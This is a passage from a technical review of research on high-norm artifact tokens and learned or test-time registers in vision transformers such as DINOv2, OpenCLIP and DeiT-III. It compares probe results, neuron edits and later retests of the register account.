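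They also tested whether individual tokens hold information about the whole image. They picked one patch token at random from each photograph, either normal or high-norm, and trained a classifier to name the photograph's content from that token alone. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the 14 datasets.

| Dataset | Normal token | High-norm token | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft types | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
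| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Places205 (scenes) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |

The aircraft result is striking because high-norm tokens mostly correspond to background patches. A patch of sky contains nothing that distinguishes one type of airliner from another, so the token's information about the aircraft must have come from other patches. Random selection of tokens cannot explain the gap, since the aircraft scores varied by only about half a point depending on which token was chosen.

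The gap is much smaller on other datasets. On ImageNet, high-norm tokens beat normal ones by 3.2 points and trailed [CLS] by 17. Normal tokens thus also hold much information about the whole image, as Ghiasi and colleagues had found in a ViT-B/16. High-norm tokens have a large advantage mainly when the classes differ in fine detail. Darcet and colleagues do not explain why the advantage varies so much between datasets.

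They inferred from these results that large, well-trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. A patch of sky surrounded by sky adds little information, so overwriting its token barely affects the image-level result. But it harms performance on dense tasks, which need information about that patch too.

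The probes best support the claim that high-norm tokens store information. They show that a classifier can read this information, but not that the network's later layers do. The main probes covered only DINOv2, so it is an assumption that high-norm tokens in DeiT-III and OpenCLIP hold the same kind of information. Stronger evidence requires changing the network. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later did this by editing the neurons responsible for the high-norm tokens, whereas Darcet and colleagues changed the training.

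### How registers work

If a network overwrites patch tokens because it has no better place to store global information, giving it extra tokens should make this unnecessary. Darcet and colleagues therefore added a few learned vectors, called registers, to the list of tokens. Like [CLS], a register belongs to no patch and starts with the same value for every image. It passes through all the layers and exchanges information with the other tokens through attention.

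Unlike the final [CLS] vector, the final register vectors are discarded, both in training and in use, and no loss applies to them. A register can therefore affect the result only through the information other tokens take from it through attention. The idea came from the Memory Transformer, a 2020 language model that used such tokens to improve translation.

Darcet and colleagues settled on four registers, which increase the network's computation by less than 2%. Sixteen registers increase it by up to 6%. The number of added parameters is negligible, with four registers adding 4,096 to the about 300 million in a ViT-Large. The larger drawback is having to train the network with the registers in place.

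Registers have no position on the image grid, so an attention map of the patches leaves them out, even though they receive attention. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) measured how much of the last layer's [CLS] attention goes to them. In DINOv2 with registers, the share was 17.9% in the small network and 25.6% in the Base one, where a single register took 23.5%. In DINOv3, the next generation, the shares were 29.1% and 30.6%. A map of the patches can therefore omit nearly a third of the attention weight, and the usual colour scale doesn't show that any is missing.

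These shares also suggest that registers do more than replace high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in Small and Base versions of DINOv2 trained without registers, yet in versions of those sizes trained with registers, the registers still receive a lot of attention.

### Results with and without registers

Darcet and colleagues trained a DeiT-III ViT-B, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-L, each once with registers and once without, using the same method both times. Adding registers eliminated patch tokens with unusually high norms in all three. In DINOv2, where they also measured the registers' norms, the high norms had moved to the registers.

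The information also moved to the registers. On the aircraft dataset, a probe on high-norm tokens scored 73.3% in a DINOv2 network without registers. In a network with one register, no high-norm patch tokens remained, and a probe on the register scored 71.1%. Accuracy on normal patch tokens hardly changed, at 15.5% without the register and 14.5% with it. These tokens also held about as much local information, with position accuracy of 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with four. Registers thus seem to repair the few overwritten patches and have little effect on the others. The close match between the high-norm tokens' score and the register's is the best support for the storage account, although it too comes only from DINOv2.

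*Vision Transformers Need Registers* compares DINOv2 ViT-L/14 networks trained with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register removed the visible artifacts from the attention maps and brought most of the benefit on dense tasks, where performance peaked at an intermediate number. ImageNet accuracy kept improving as registers were added.

The gains on standard tasks were small. DINOv2's score for labelling pixels in ADE20k rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. The other two networks' scores on these tasks changed by at most 0.2 points, although OpenCLIP's depth estimates improved. The effects on LOST were much larger, and the table gives its CorLoc scores on VOC 2007.

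| Network | Vectors used | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | Values | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | Values | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | Keys | 35.3 | 55.4 |
| DINO ViT-S/16 | Keys | 61.9 | not tested |

Registers closed about three quarters of the gap between DINOv2 and DINO. The remaining 6.5 points may not come from artifacts, because the two networks also differ in size and patch size. Siméoni and colleagues had found that LOST scored slightly lower with a larger DINO network (60.1 with ViT-B/16) and clearly lower with smaller patches (55.5 with ViT-S/8). Darcet and colleagues also adjusted the similarities by hand before counting connections, so their scores are less comparable with the original one.

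The large improvement in LOST was measured using key and value vectors, not the weights on an attention map. Darcet and colleagues show pictures of the attention maps, which do look much cleaner. However, they did not repeat the overlap test that Caron and colleagues had used for DINO, so they give no figure for how much better the cleaned maps match objects. Removing the artifacts also does not establish that the remaining bright patches matter to the output.

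The registers' attention maps differed from one another. In some photographs, individual registers attended to different objects. Averaged over many images, one register attended more to the borders, while the others focused nearer the centre. The training was not designed to produce these differences. All the registers spread their attention widely, as [CLS] does, while a typical patch token attends mostly to its own surroundings.

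### Why OpenCLIP did not improve

Registers also removed OpenCLIP's high-norm tokens, but the model's LOST score fell on all three photo collections, from 38.8 to 37.1 on VOC 2007, from 44.3 to 42.0 on VOC 2012 and from 31.0 to 27.9 on COCO. This contradicts the paper's caption, according to which registers make all the models more suitable for object discovery.

Darcet and colleagues found a likely reason when they examined the intermediate steps of LOST on an example image. In the network without registers, the artifacts were clearly visible when LOST used keys or queries, but not when it used values, and they had used values for OpenCLIP. The unusual part of these tokens' vectors apparently lies in the null space of the matrix that computes the values, meaning that the matrix maps it to zero. The artifacts therefore did not affect LOST's results for OpenCLIP. *Vision Transformers Don't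 Need Trained Registers* likewise found only a marginal gain for OpenCLIP after adding an untrained register to the already trained network.

This explains why the score did not rise, but not why it fell. With only one network trained in each condition, the drop could be ordinary variation between training runs, even though it appeared on all three collections.

In OpenCLIP, the artifacts are visible in the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, but not in the value vectors, which determine what each patch contributes. A background patch can therefore be the brightest spot on the attention map even though the unusual part of its token never reaches [CLS] in that layer. This resembles an attention sink more than a store of global information, and the two accounts may fit different models. Deciding between them would require measuring the value vectors at the bright spots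 across many images, which Darcet and colleagues left for future work.

### Registers in later models

Meta has released versions of DINOv2 with registers, and its successor, DINOv3, includes four registers as standard. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 6.7 billion parameters, about six times the size of the largest DINOv2 model. In early trials without registers, high-norm tokens appeared in the sky and other empty areas, much as they had in earlier models.

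In the DINOv3 trials, Siméoni and colleagues also compared registers with two alternatives from research on language models, training each version for 150,000 steps. The attention bias gives each attention layer an extra learned key and value. These can absorb attention, but they are the same for every image and cannot store anything about it. Value gating adds a learned vector to the output of attention.

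| Method | ADE20k score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four registers | 53.0 | 86.6% |
| Value gating | 52.2 | 86.3% |
| Attention bias | 52.7 | 86.5% |
| No treatment | 53.2 | 86.4% |

The attention bias reduced the high-norm tokens but left some, while registers eliminated them. This fits the storage account, because a fixed key and value would have been enough if the network only needed somewhere to put surplus attention. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one training run per method and norm maps of a few images. The network with registers also scored 0.2 points lower on ADE20k than the untreated one, so it did not reproduce the benefit on dense tasks that Darcet and colleagues had reported for DINOv2.

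*ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is another recent model that includes registers by default. It updates the standard vision transformer with several newer components and uses four registers at every size, from 22 million to 449 million parameters. Adding registers at first lowered the Base model's ImageNet accuracy from 84.02% to 83.90%. ViT-5 rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the patch's position, and the researchers found that leaving the registers unrotated skewed attention towards some positions. Giving the registers their own rotations raised accuracy to 84.16%. ViT-5's attention maps are cleaner than DeiT-III's, but Wang and colleagues credit both the registers and the new position encoding, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of registers.

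Meta's Xray-Visual, which handles images and video, also uses registers. Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Xray-Visual Models* that the registers improve its performance on video. The model saves computation by dropping patches that receive little attention from [CLS]. Artifacts could seriously harm its performance, because it would keep an empty patch that attracts a lot of attention and drop a useful one.

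Some models use registers for new purposes. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds them to every frame of an image sequence, uses them to pass information between frames, and keeps their outputs for later tasks. *JVT* (2026), a video generator, inserts them partway through the network and can use them to supply the desired class and the current noise level. These tokens are still called registers, although the original registers were blank tokens whose outputs the network discarded.

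Not every model uses registers. *Growing to See* (2026) trained a ViT-L with the public DINOv3 recipe for ImageNet, which switches them off, so a reader of an attention map has to check the version of a model and not just its name. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) has since re-examined the training methods that Darcet and colleagues studied.

Registers also do not prevent one kind of damage to patch tokens. During DINOv3's long training, performance on dense tasks began to fall after about 200,000 steps, but the norm map did not show the problem because patch norms stayed stable. Siméoni and colleagues compared patch tokens with one another and found that each was becoming similar to more and more unrelated patches, while patch tokens in general grew closer to [CLS]. They repaired the patch tokens with an extra loss, called Gram anchoring, that pulls the similarities between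 patches back towards those of an earlier version of the network.

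## Moving the artifacts by editing a few neurons

The probes by Darcet and colleagues did not settle whether the network needs its high-norm tokens, or whether it needs them where they appear. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid, Efros and Gandelsman tested this on already trained networks, without retraining them. They found a few neurons that produce the high-norm tokens. Editing those neurons let them move the bright spots of an attention map to any patch they chose, or off the image.

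### Finding the neurons

A neuron in a layer's MLP computes one number for each token, called its activation. The MLP multiplies this number by a fixed vector of output weights and adds the result to the token:

$$x_p \leftarrow x_p + \sum_n a_n(p)\, w_n$$

Here *x* is the token at position *p*, *a* is the activation of neuron *n* at that position, and *w* is the neuron's output weight vector. If both the activation and the weights are large, a single neuron can greatly increase a token's norm.

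Jiang and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and recorded the norm of the longest patch vector after each attention step and each MLP. This norm jumped after the layer 6 MLP, and strong [CLS] attention to single patches followed. This order suggests that the MLP creates the long vectors and that they cause the attention peaks.

They then compared the activations of layer 6's neurons on the highest-norm patch token with those on a randomly chosen ordinary token. Fewer than ten of the layer's 3,072 neurons consistently had large activations on the highest-norm token. The same neurons were active on the other high-norm tokens and on little else, so a map of their activations over the image nearly matches the norm map.

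Some neurons in earlier layers already showed this pattern, and editing them changed the neurons in layer 6 as well. The researchers therefore searched the layers before the jump:

1. Run a set of images through the network and list the positions in each image where the patch token's norm exceeds a cutoff (75 for OpenCLIP).
2. For every neuron up to layer 5, average the activation over the listed positions in each image, and then over all images.
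3. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.

Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons. The search ignores activations at other positions, so it could also select a neuron that is strongly active everywhere. Editing the selected neurons and observing the effect tests how good the selection is.

### Moving a peak to another patch

The edit takes each register neuron's highest activation on the image, writes it at a chosen token, and sets the neuron to zero at every other token. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 9 on one patch of sky, 6 on another and almost 0 elsewhere. To move the artifact to a dog's nose, the edit writes 9 at the nose and 0 everywhere else, including both patches of sky. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

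In OpenCLIP, the chosen patch took on the high norm and received the strongest [CLS] attention in the last layer, while the other patches no longer stood out. The researchers also chose several patches at once and arranged the artifacts in the shape of a heart.

Two control experiments support the choice of neurons. Making the same edit to random neurons, with the same number in each layer, did not move the artifacts. Giving the random neurons the high activations copied from the register neurons did not help either. The output weights must therefore matter as well as the size of the activation, and the register neurons' output weights are unusually large in a few fixed entries of the vector.

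The method also worked on DINOv2 ViT-L/14, where the long vectors appear after the MLP of layer 17. For this network, the researchers raised the cutoff to 150 and edited 45 neurons.

### Test-time registers

Jiang and colleagues added one extra token, filled with zeros, and moved the activations there to clear artifacts from the image. This token, which they call a test-time register, has no learned values, unlike the registers that Darcet and colleagues trained with the network. Starting it from random values or from the average patch token made almost no difference. Adding more registers also changed little. With five, their total contribution to the other tokens in the last attention layer had a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the contribution of one.

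The blank token gains information about the image as it passes through the layers. A linear probe on DINOv2's test-time register classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, the same as a probe on the original high-norm tokens. A probe on a patch token from the centre of the image scored 73.3%, and one on [CLS] scored 85.6%.

The table compares the networks before and after the edit. The ImageNet and ADE20k scores come from linear probes, and the LOST scores were measured on VOC 2007. The last column gives the overlap between human-drawn outlines and a mask made from the last layer's [CLS] attention, averaged over all heads, on 4,276 ImageNet photographs.

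| Network | ImageNet | ADE20k | LOST | Attention map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.3 | 48.2 | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 33.9 |
| DINOv2, test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 53.8 | 38.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 77.4 | 40.2 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 77.5 | 40.3 | 30.9 | 40.0 |

On ADE20k, DINOv2 with a test-time register matches the version with trained registers. On LOST, the test-time register recovers most of the difference, with gains of 21.6 points on VOC 2007, 21.1 on VOC 2012 and 16.5 on COCO. Each LOST score is the best over keys, queries and values from the last four layers, so fixing one choice in advance might give lower scores. The version with trained registers comes from a separate training run, so small differences between the two versions could be due to chance.

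The last column shows how much the attention maps overlap with objects, which Darcet and colleagues did not report. DINOv2's maps look much cleaner after the edit, but their overlap with objects rose by only 0.6 points. This is probably because the artifacts cover very few patches, so removing them changes the picture more than the mask. The network with trained registers had even lower overlap, although it labelled more pixels correctly as object or background (91.4% compared with 87.6%).

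OpenCLIP shows the opposite pattern. The overlap between its attention maps and objects rose by 5.3 points, but its LOST score hardly changed. Better attention maps therefore do not guarantee better patch features, or vice versa.

### What a movable peak means for readers of maps

OpenCLIP can classify photographs without further training by comparing each photograph's vector with the vectors of written class names. The ViT-B/16 network correctly classified 71.3% of ImageNet photographs both before and after the researchers moved the artifacts into the blank token. When they instead set the register neurons to zero everywhere, accuracy fell to 55.6%.

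An attention peak on a patch of sky can therefore mark a computation that the network relies on but that could happen at another position. It would be wrong to conclude from the peak that the model recognised an airliner by the sky, or to dismiss the peak as noise that could be deleted. These tokens tend to form on uniform patches, so the peak's position indicates something about the photograph, but not which content the prediction depends on.

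An experiment on written text suggests that the content of a peak's own patch may even count for less than usual. Writing the name of a wrong object on a photograph easily fools CLIP, and this attack succeeded on 50.5% of about 1,000 photographs. Jiang and colleagues located the writing with text-recognition software and moved the artifacts onto it, which cut the success rate to 7.5%. Painting over the writing with its average colour cut it to 7.6%, so moving the artifacts hid the text from the rest of the network about as well as painting over it. The resulting attention map would be brightest at the patches containing the text that CLIP could no longer use.

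The artifacts can also carry over into models that use a vision transformer as their image encoder. LLaVA-Llama-3-8B passes image tokens from such an encoder to a language model, and the encoder's high-norm tokens showed up as peaks in the language model's attention. Editing 100 of the encoder's roughly 100,000 neurons removed the peaks, while the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. In one example, the question was about the man closest to the camera, and the cleaner map showed that the model had attended to the wrong man, which the artifacts had made harder to see.

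### A store of information or a constant bias

If the position of a high-norm token doesn't matter, its content might not matter either. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed that such tokens serve as constant biases, fixed terms that a layer adds regardless of the input. They studied token vectors in which a few entries are about 1,000 times larger than the median entry. The language model LLaMA2-7B has at most four such entries at a time. Setting them to zero wrecked the model's predictions, but setting them to their average over many texts changed almost nothing.

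Sun and colleagues found similar entries in the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2. These entries always occupied the same few positions in the vector, though the patches containing them varied from image to image. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero greatly reduced ImageNet accuracy, but setting them to their averages had a negligible effect.

Layer normalisation, which rescales each token before attention, could explain how a patch token turns into a constant. If a vector has 767 entries of size 1 and one of size 300, its root mean square is about 10.9. Dividing by that leaves the large entry at 27.6 and shrinks the others to 0.09. The image information in the small entries then has little influence on the token's key and value. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this effect in language models, but the arithmetic is the same for images.

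A constant key *k'* and value *v'* change the output of an attention head in a simple way. If the head gives them a share β of the weight, then

$$\text{output}_i = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j A_{ij} v_j + \beta_i v', \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d})}{\exp(q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}) + \sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where *A* holds the weights that the head would have given the other tokens without the constant. With β at 0.9, the other tokens contribute only a tenth of what they otherwise would. The constant gives the head a place to put weight that it would otherwise have to spread over the patches. If someone deletes the constant, that weight returns to the patches and their contribution grows tenfold. This could account for much of the damage from zeroing the register neurons.

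Jiang and colleagues tested the bias account. They averaged the keys and values of OpenCLIP's test-time register over 1,000 images, gave each attention head its own fixed pair, and set the register neurons to zero. Accuracy recovered from 55.6% to 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens remained in any layer. For this task, constants that carry no information about the particular image can therefore fully replace the register.

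Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on trained registers, replacing all the registers in DINOv2, at every layer, with their averages over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy barely changed. It went from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest network, 84.8% to 85.0% in the Base one, and 86.3% to 86.2% in the Large one, and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. They concluded that registers act as learned biases, not as a place to gather information about the image.

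That conclusion goes further than classification accuracy can support, because registers do carry such information. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained decoders to rebuild photographs from the frozen outputs of DINOv2 and DINOv3. A decoder given only the four registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects. When they kept a photograph's patch tokens and swapped in the registers from a recoloured copy, the average colour of the rebuilt image shifted towards the copy's.

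The evidence for test-time registers is weaker. In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a moderate correlation between properties of the register vectors and how much of a photograph's structure is coarse and slowly varying.

These findings are easier to reconcile than the two accounts. A linear probe or trained decoder can amplify small vector entries that the network's own normalisation suppresses, so information can be present without affecting the prediction. The substitution tests show that recognising ImageNet classes hardly depends on the image-specific part of these tokens, which favours the bias account for that task. The tests don't show whether other uses of the network depend on it. The DINOv3 trials with a learned attention bias are some evidence against a pure bias account.

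Large activations and attention peaks can still be distinct under this account. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) separated the two in language models by changing where normalisation takes place. They concluded that massive activations work like extra parameters of the whole model, whereas attention sinks adjust the output of individual heads.

### Repairs that need some training

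Test-time registers need no training, but someone has to choose the cutoff, the layers and the number of neurons for each network. Hong and colleagues criticise this and select the layers automatically. They compare how strongly each part of the network responds to real token vectors and to random vectors of the same length, then search around the layers where the ratio of the two responses is largest. Their method still requires choosing some settings, such as how many layers and neurons to keep.

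Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, train registers into a finished network instead. They make two copies of the network, a frozen teacher and a student with 16 added registers. The teacher processes ten versions of each photograph, nine of them randomly shifted and sometimes mirrored. They then realign its patch features with the original photograph and average them. This reduces artifacts because artifacts don't move with the image. If a photograph of a dog shifts by two patches, the dog shifts with it, but an artifact may turn up anywhere, so averaging the realigned features preserves the dog and dilutes the artifact.

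The student learns to produce these averaged features from the unshifted photograph. Training changes only the registers, the position embeddings, the step that turns pixels into vectors, and the last layer. It needs no labels and ran on four graphics cards, far fewer than retraining a large network would take.

Chen and colleagues raised the ADE20k score of a Base-sized DINOv2 from 47.8 to 48.7, a gain similar to that from a test-time register in the Large network. They raised the score of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from 37.7 to 39.3, while the test-time register had added only 0.1. The studies used different evaluation set-ups, and the extra gain may not come from the registers. For the CLIP models, the teacher's last layer used a modified attention that favours neighbouring patches, which the student could also have learned from.

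Chen and colleagues also report that the artifacts in OpenCLIP generally have *shorter* vectors than the patches around them. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found OpenCLIP's artifacts by looking for long vectors. The difference may come from where the vectors were measured. For CLIP models, Chen and colleagues take the student's features from the value vectors of the last layer. Darcet and colleagues had found that the unusual part of OpenCLIP's high-norm tokens seems to vanish when the network computes those values, so a token could be very long before that step and short after it. If so, the same artifact can appear bright or dark in a norm map of OpenCLIP, depending on where the norms are measured.

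Fine-tuning can also remove the artifacts without registers. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (*SINDER*, 2024) repaired DINOv2 by fine-tuning it on a small dataset with a penalty that encourages smooth patch features. They traced the artifacts to the leading left singular vector of the network's weights, roughly the output direction that the weights amplify most. This fits the finding that the large activations occupy the same few entries of the activation vector in every photograph.

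Removing the high norms may leave a deeper problem unsolved. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch token most similar to [CLS] lay inside the box around the object. In a ViT trained on labels, it did so for 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with trained registers. In OpenCLIP, the figures were 39.8% and 37.6%. Registers had removed the high norms in both models. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are only a symptom of how these networks spread information about the object into the background, and their own fix changes how [CLS] gathers information during the original training. Their score measures similarity between token vectors, not attention, and they did not report it for test-time registers. But those registers also work by moving the high norms, so there is little reason to expect them to score better.

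## Tests of the register account on other models

Most of the evidence for the storage account comes from DINOv2, the only model on which Darcet and colleagues ran their main probes. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues retested five of the original claims on pretrained networks from six model families. Much of the account held up in ordinary vision transformers, but bright spots on attention maps and long vectors did not always occur together. Shi and colleagues go further and argue that long vectors are only a late symptom of a fault that registers do not fix.

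### Bright spots without long vectors

Darcet and colleagues treat isolated bright spots on an attention map and high-norm tokens as the same phenomenon. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested this by comparing each photograph's attention map, averaged over heads, with its norm map. The two maps were nearly identical in DINOv2 ViT-g, but in the smaller ViT-L a patch could dominate the attention map without standing out on the norm map. Baxevanakis and colleagues call such a patch's token a high-attention token, to distinguish it from a high-norm token.

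They show the mismatch on four photographs and don't count how often it occurs. However, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* identified neurons that produce long vectors in DINOv2 ViT-L, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found that a few of these vectors remained at the output. So the two kinds of token overlap in ViT-L, but a norm map can miss an attention peak.

A finding in the paper's appendix may explain how this happens. In the last layer of ViT-L, certain tokens had unusually long keys but unusually short queries and values. A token with a long key can attract a large attention weight but add little to the output if its value is short, which is the usual pattern of an attention sink. Such a sink doesn't require a long output vector, because the layer computes keys from its input tokens, while the norm map shows its output tokens.

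In OpenCLIP's Base network, by contrast, the artifacts had short queries, keys and values in the last layer but long output vectors. This fits the earlier suspicion that the same artifact can look dark or bright depending on where the norm is measured. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no pattern common to all the networks they examined, so a norm map can't replace an attention map in a model where nobody has compared the two.

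### Small networks and the 2% cutoff

They tested a second claim, that high-norm tokens emerge in networks with more than 300 million parameters. They found such tokens in the largest versions of DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, but also in DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP Base. OpenCLIP Base had much higher norms than the larger OpenCLIP Huge. DINO and DINOv2 Base had no visible artifacts.

This corrects the original paper less than it seems to. Darcet and colleagues had already reported outliers in Base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, and their size threshold came from DINOv2, where the retest matches their result. The new case is DeiT-III Small. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) also found high-norm tokens there, but it shares an author with the retest, so the two studies are not fully independent.

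Whether DeiT-III Small has outliers depends on the definition. In OpenCLIP Base the norms form two separate groups, as they do in DINOv2 ViT-g. In DeiT-III Small they form a single group, mostly between 200 and 900, with a tail that reaches 1,400. Baxevanakis and colleagues describe its norm map as showing noise rather than clear artifacts. Bach and colleagues report that registers only partly reduced the high-norm tokens in DeiT-III Small, whereas Darcet and colleagues had eliminated them in DeiT-III Base. Perhaps registers work best when there is a distinct group of tokens to replace, but neither study tests this.

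The original norm cutoff of 150 would label nearly every token in DeiT-III Small as high-norm, so for their probes, Baxevanakis and colleagues defined outliers as the 2% of patch tokens with the largest norms in each network. This adjusts for scale, but it labels some tokens as outliers even in networks that have no real ones. In DINOv2 Small, the labeled tokens are the upper end of an ordinary spread of norms.

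Labeling a fixed share of tokens as outliers can also mix artifacts with ordinary tokens. If only 0.5% of a network's tokens are artifacts, three quarters of the outlier group are ordinary tokens, which shrinks any real difference between the groups. If 5% are artifacts, more than half of them end up in the normal group. The rule suits DINOv2 ViT-g best, since 2.37% of its tokens exceeded the original cutoff. For networks with a gap between the two groups, a cutoff placed in that gap would have been safer.

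### What the longest tokens hold

The retest confirmed that high-norm tokens in DINOv2 ViT-g tend to come from patches that resemble their neighbours. Artifact patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in areas with little information. OpenCLIP Base and DeiT-III Medium showed similar patterns. In DINOv2 Small, the highest-norm tokens were instead on patches that differed from their surroundings, which makes this network a useful comparison for the probes.

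Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the linear probes for grid position, patch pixels and ImageNet class on these four networks. Each cell below gives the result for normal tokens, then for the longest 2%. Lower pixel error is better.

| Network | Position accuracy (%) | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
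| DeiT-III Medium | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2 Small | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |

The last column best supports extending the storage account beyond DINOv2. In OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, the tokens with the longest vectors predicted the class about ten points better than normal tokens. In DINOv2 Small the difference was only 1.4 points, so a relatively long vector alone doesn't mean that a token holds extra information about the whole image.

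For DINOv2 ViT-g, Baxevanakis and colleagues found a gap of 18.3 points between high-norm and normal tokens, far larger than the 3.2 points that Darcet and colleagues had measured on ImageNet. High-norm tokens scored about the same in both studies (68.3% and 69.0%), but normal tokens scored 50.0%, compared with 65.8% in the earlier study. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained their classifiers on only 200,000 photographs, each with at least one outlier, which may have lowered the scores of normal tokens more. High-norm tokens scored higher in both studies, but the size of the gap clearly depends on the set-up.

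The pixel errors also support the account. In the first three networks, the longest tokens come from uniform patches, which should be easy to rebuild from a single colour. The probe still did much worse on these tokens, so they have probably lost information about their own patches. Lost information isn't needed to explain the higher error in DINOv2 Small, because its longest tokens come from distinctive patches, which are harder to rebuild anyway.

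The position probe gives weaker evidence. The paper lists OpenCLIP among the networks that support the original claim, but the probe identified the correct position slightly more often from OpenCLIP's longest tokens than from its normal ones, and Baxevanakis and colleagues say they prioritise this measure. The support comes from the probe's average error, which was 6.38 patches for the longest tokens and 3.87 for normal ones. Always guessing the centre of the image would have given an average error of 5.35 patches.

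A probe can have higher accuracy and also a larger average error if the tokens mostly appear in a few places. Suppose most high-norm tokens sit in the top left or bottom right corner. A probe that guesses one of the two corners will often be exactly right, but when it is wrong, it misses by the whole diagonal. Position accuracy therefore reflects where high-norm tokens tend to appear as well as the information they contain. Darcet and colleagues had seen strong position preferences in DINOv2, but the retest doesn't correct for them.

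### Networks that merge patches

Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested Swin and PVT, two hierarchical vision transformers that start with small patches and merge them in stages. Swin restricts attention to local windows, and PVT computes it over a reduced set of keys and values. Neither has a [CLS] token, so the researchers averaged the patch tokens to represent the image.

High-norm tokens appeared in both Swin and PVT, in networks with fewer than 90 million parameters, but the rest of the account mostly failed. Swin's high-norm tokens formed clusters on meaningful parts of the image instead of isolated spots. In Swin-S, they were slightly better than normal tokens at predicting the class (76.2% against 74.1%) and at rebuilding their own patch. In PVT-b2, they were worse at both, with a class accuracy of 63.5% against 69.3%. The norm cutoff is unlikely to explain the PVT result, because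 the norms in that network form two clear groups.

A probe also predicted the position of PVT-b2's longest tokens with 100% accuracy, compared with 37.8% for normal tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to PVT's convolutions, which combine neighbouring patches and so preserve the layout of the image. But normal tokens pass through the same convolutions. PVT's final grid has only 7 by 7 tokens, so the longest 2% amount to about one token per photograph. If that token is nearly always in the same place, a probe can predict its position without using any positional information in the vector. Accuracy rose steadily with the norm, which fits either explanation. Counting where the longest tokens fall would help decide between them.

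### Registers and accuracy

The fifth claim was that registers remove artifacts without harming performance. Baxevanakis and colleagues could test it only on DINOv2, since the other models had no public versions with registers. With registers, the attention maps of ViT-g were clean, and ImageNet accuracy rose slightly at every model size.

| DINOv2 version | Small | Base | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
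| Without registers | 81.15% | 84.33% | 86.12% | 86.90% |
| With registers | 81.65% | 84.71% | 86.80% | 87.29% |

The Small and Base networks gained about as much as the giant one, although they had no visible artifacts to remove. In at least those two, the improvement must come from something other than removing artifacts, such as the extra tokens themselves or differences between training runs.

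The researchers also trained new classifiers that could use the registers' output. Adding the registers to [CLS] and the average patch token lowered accuracy from 82.28% to 82.12% in the Small network and from 85.07% to 84.92% in the Base network, and raised it by 0.12 points in the Large network. The registers thus gave the classifier very little new information. A classifier that used the registers and the average patch token without [CLS] still did well, which Baxevanakis and colleagues take as further proof that registers hold global information. But they did not test the average patch token alone, and it could account for most of that accuracy.

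*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* gives another reason to doubt that classification needs the registers' image-specific content. Setting the registers to zero lowered accuracy by up to 36.6 points, but replacing them with averages, noise or registers from other images caused no such drop.

Baxevanakis and colleagues end by calling the cause of the artifacts an open question. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* had identified the neurons through which a finished network produces long vectors, but that finding doesn't explain why training leads to such neurons. Shi and colleagues propose an explanation.

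### Patch score and Point-in-Box

In Shi and colleagues' account, a vision transformer learns early in training to spread information about the object into background tokens. They call this lazy aggregation, and think it happens because labels for whole images don't mark which patches matter, background patches are plentiful, and global attention lets any patch collect information from any other. They see high-norm tokens, which develop later and in large networks, as an extreme form of the same behavior.

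They measure the habit with a patch score, the cosine similarity between a patch token's output vector and the [CLS] vector:

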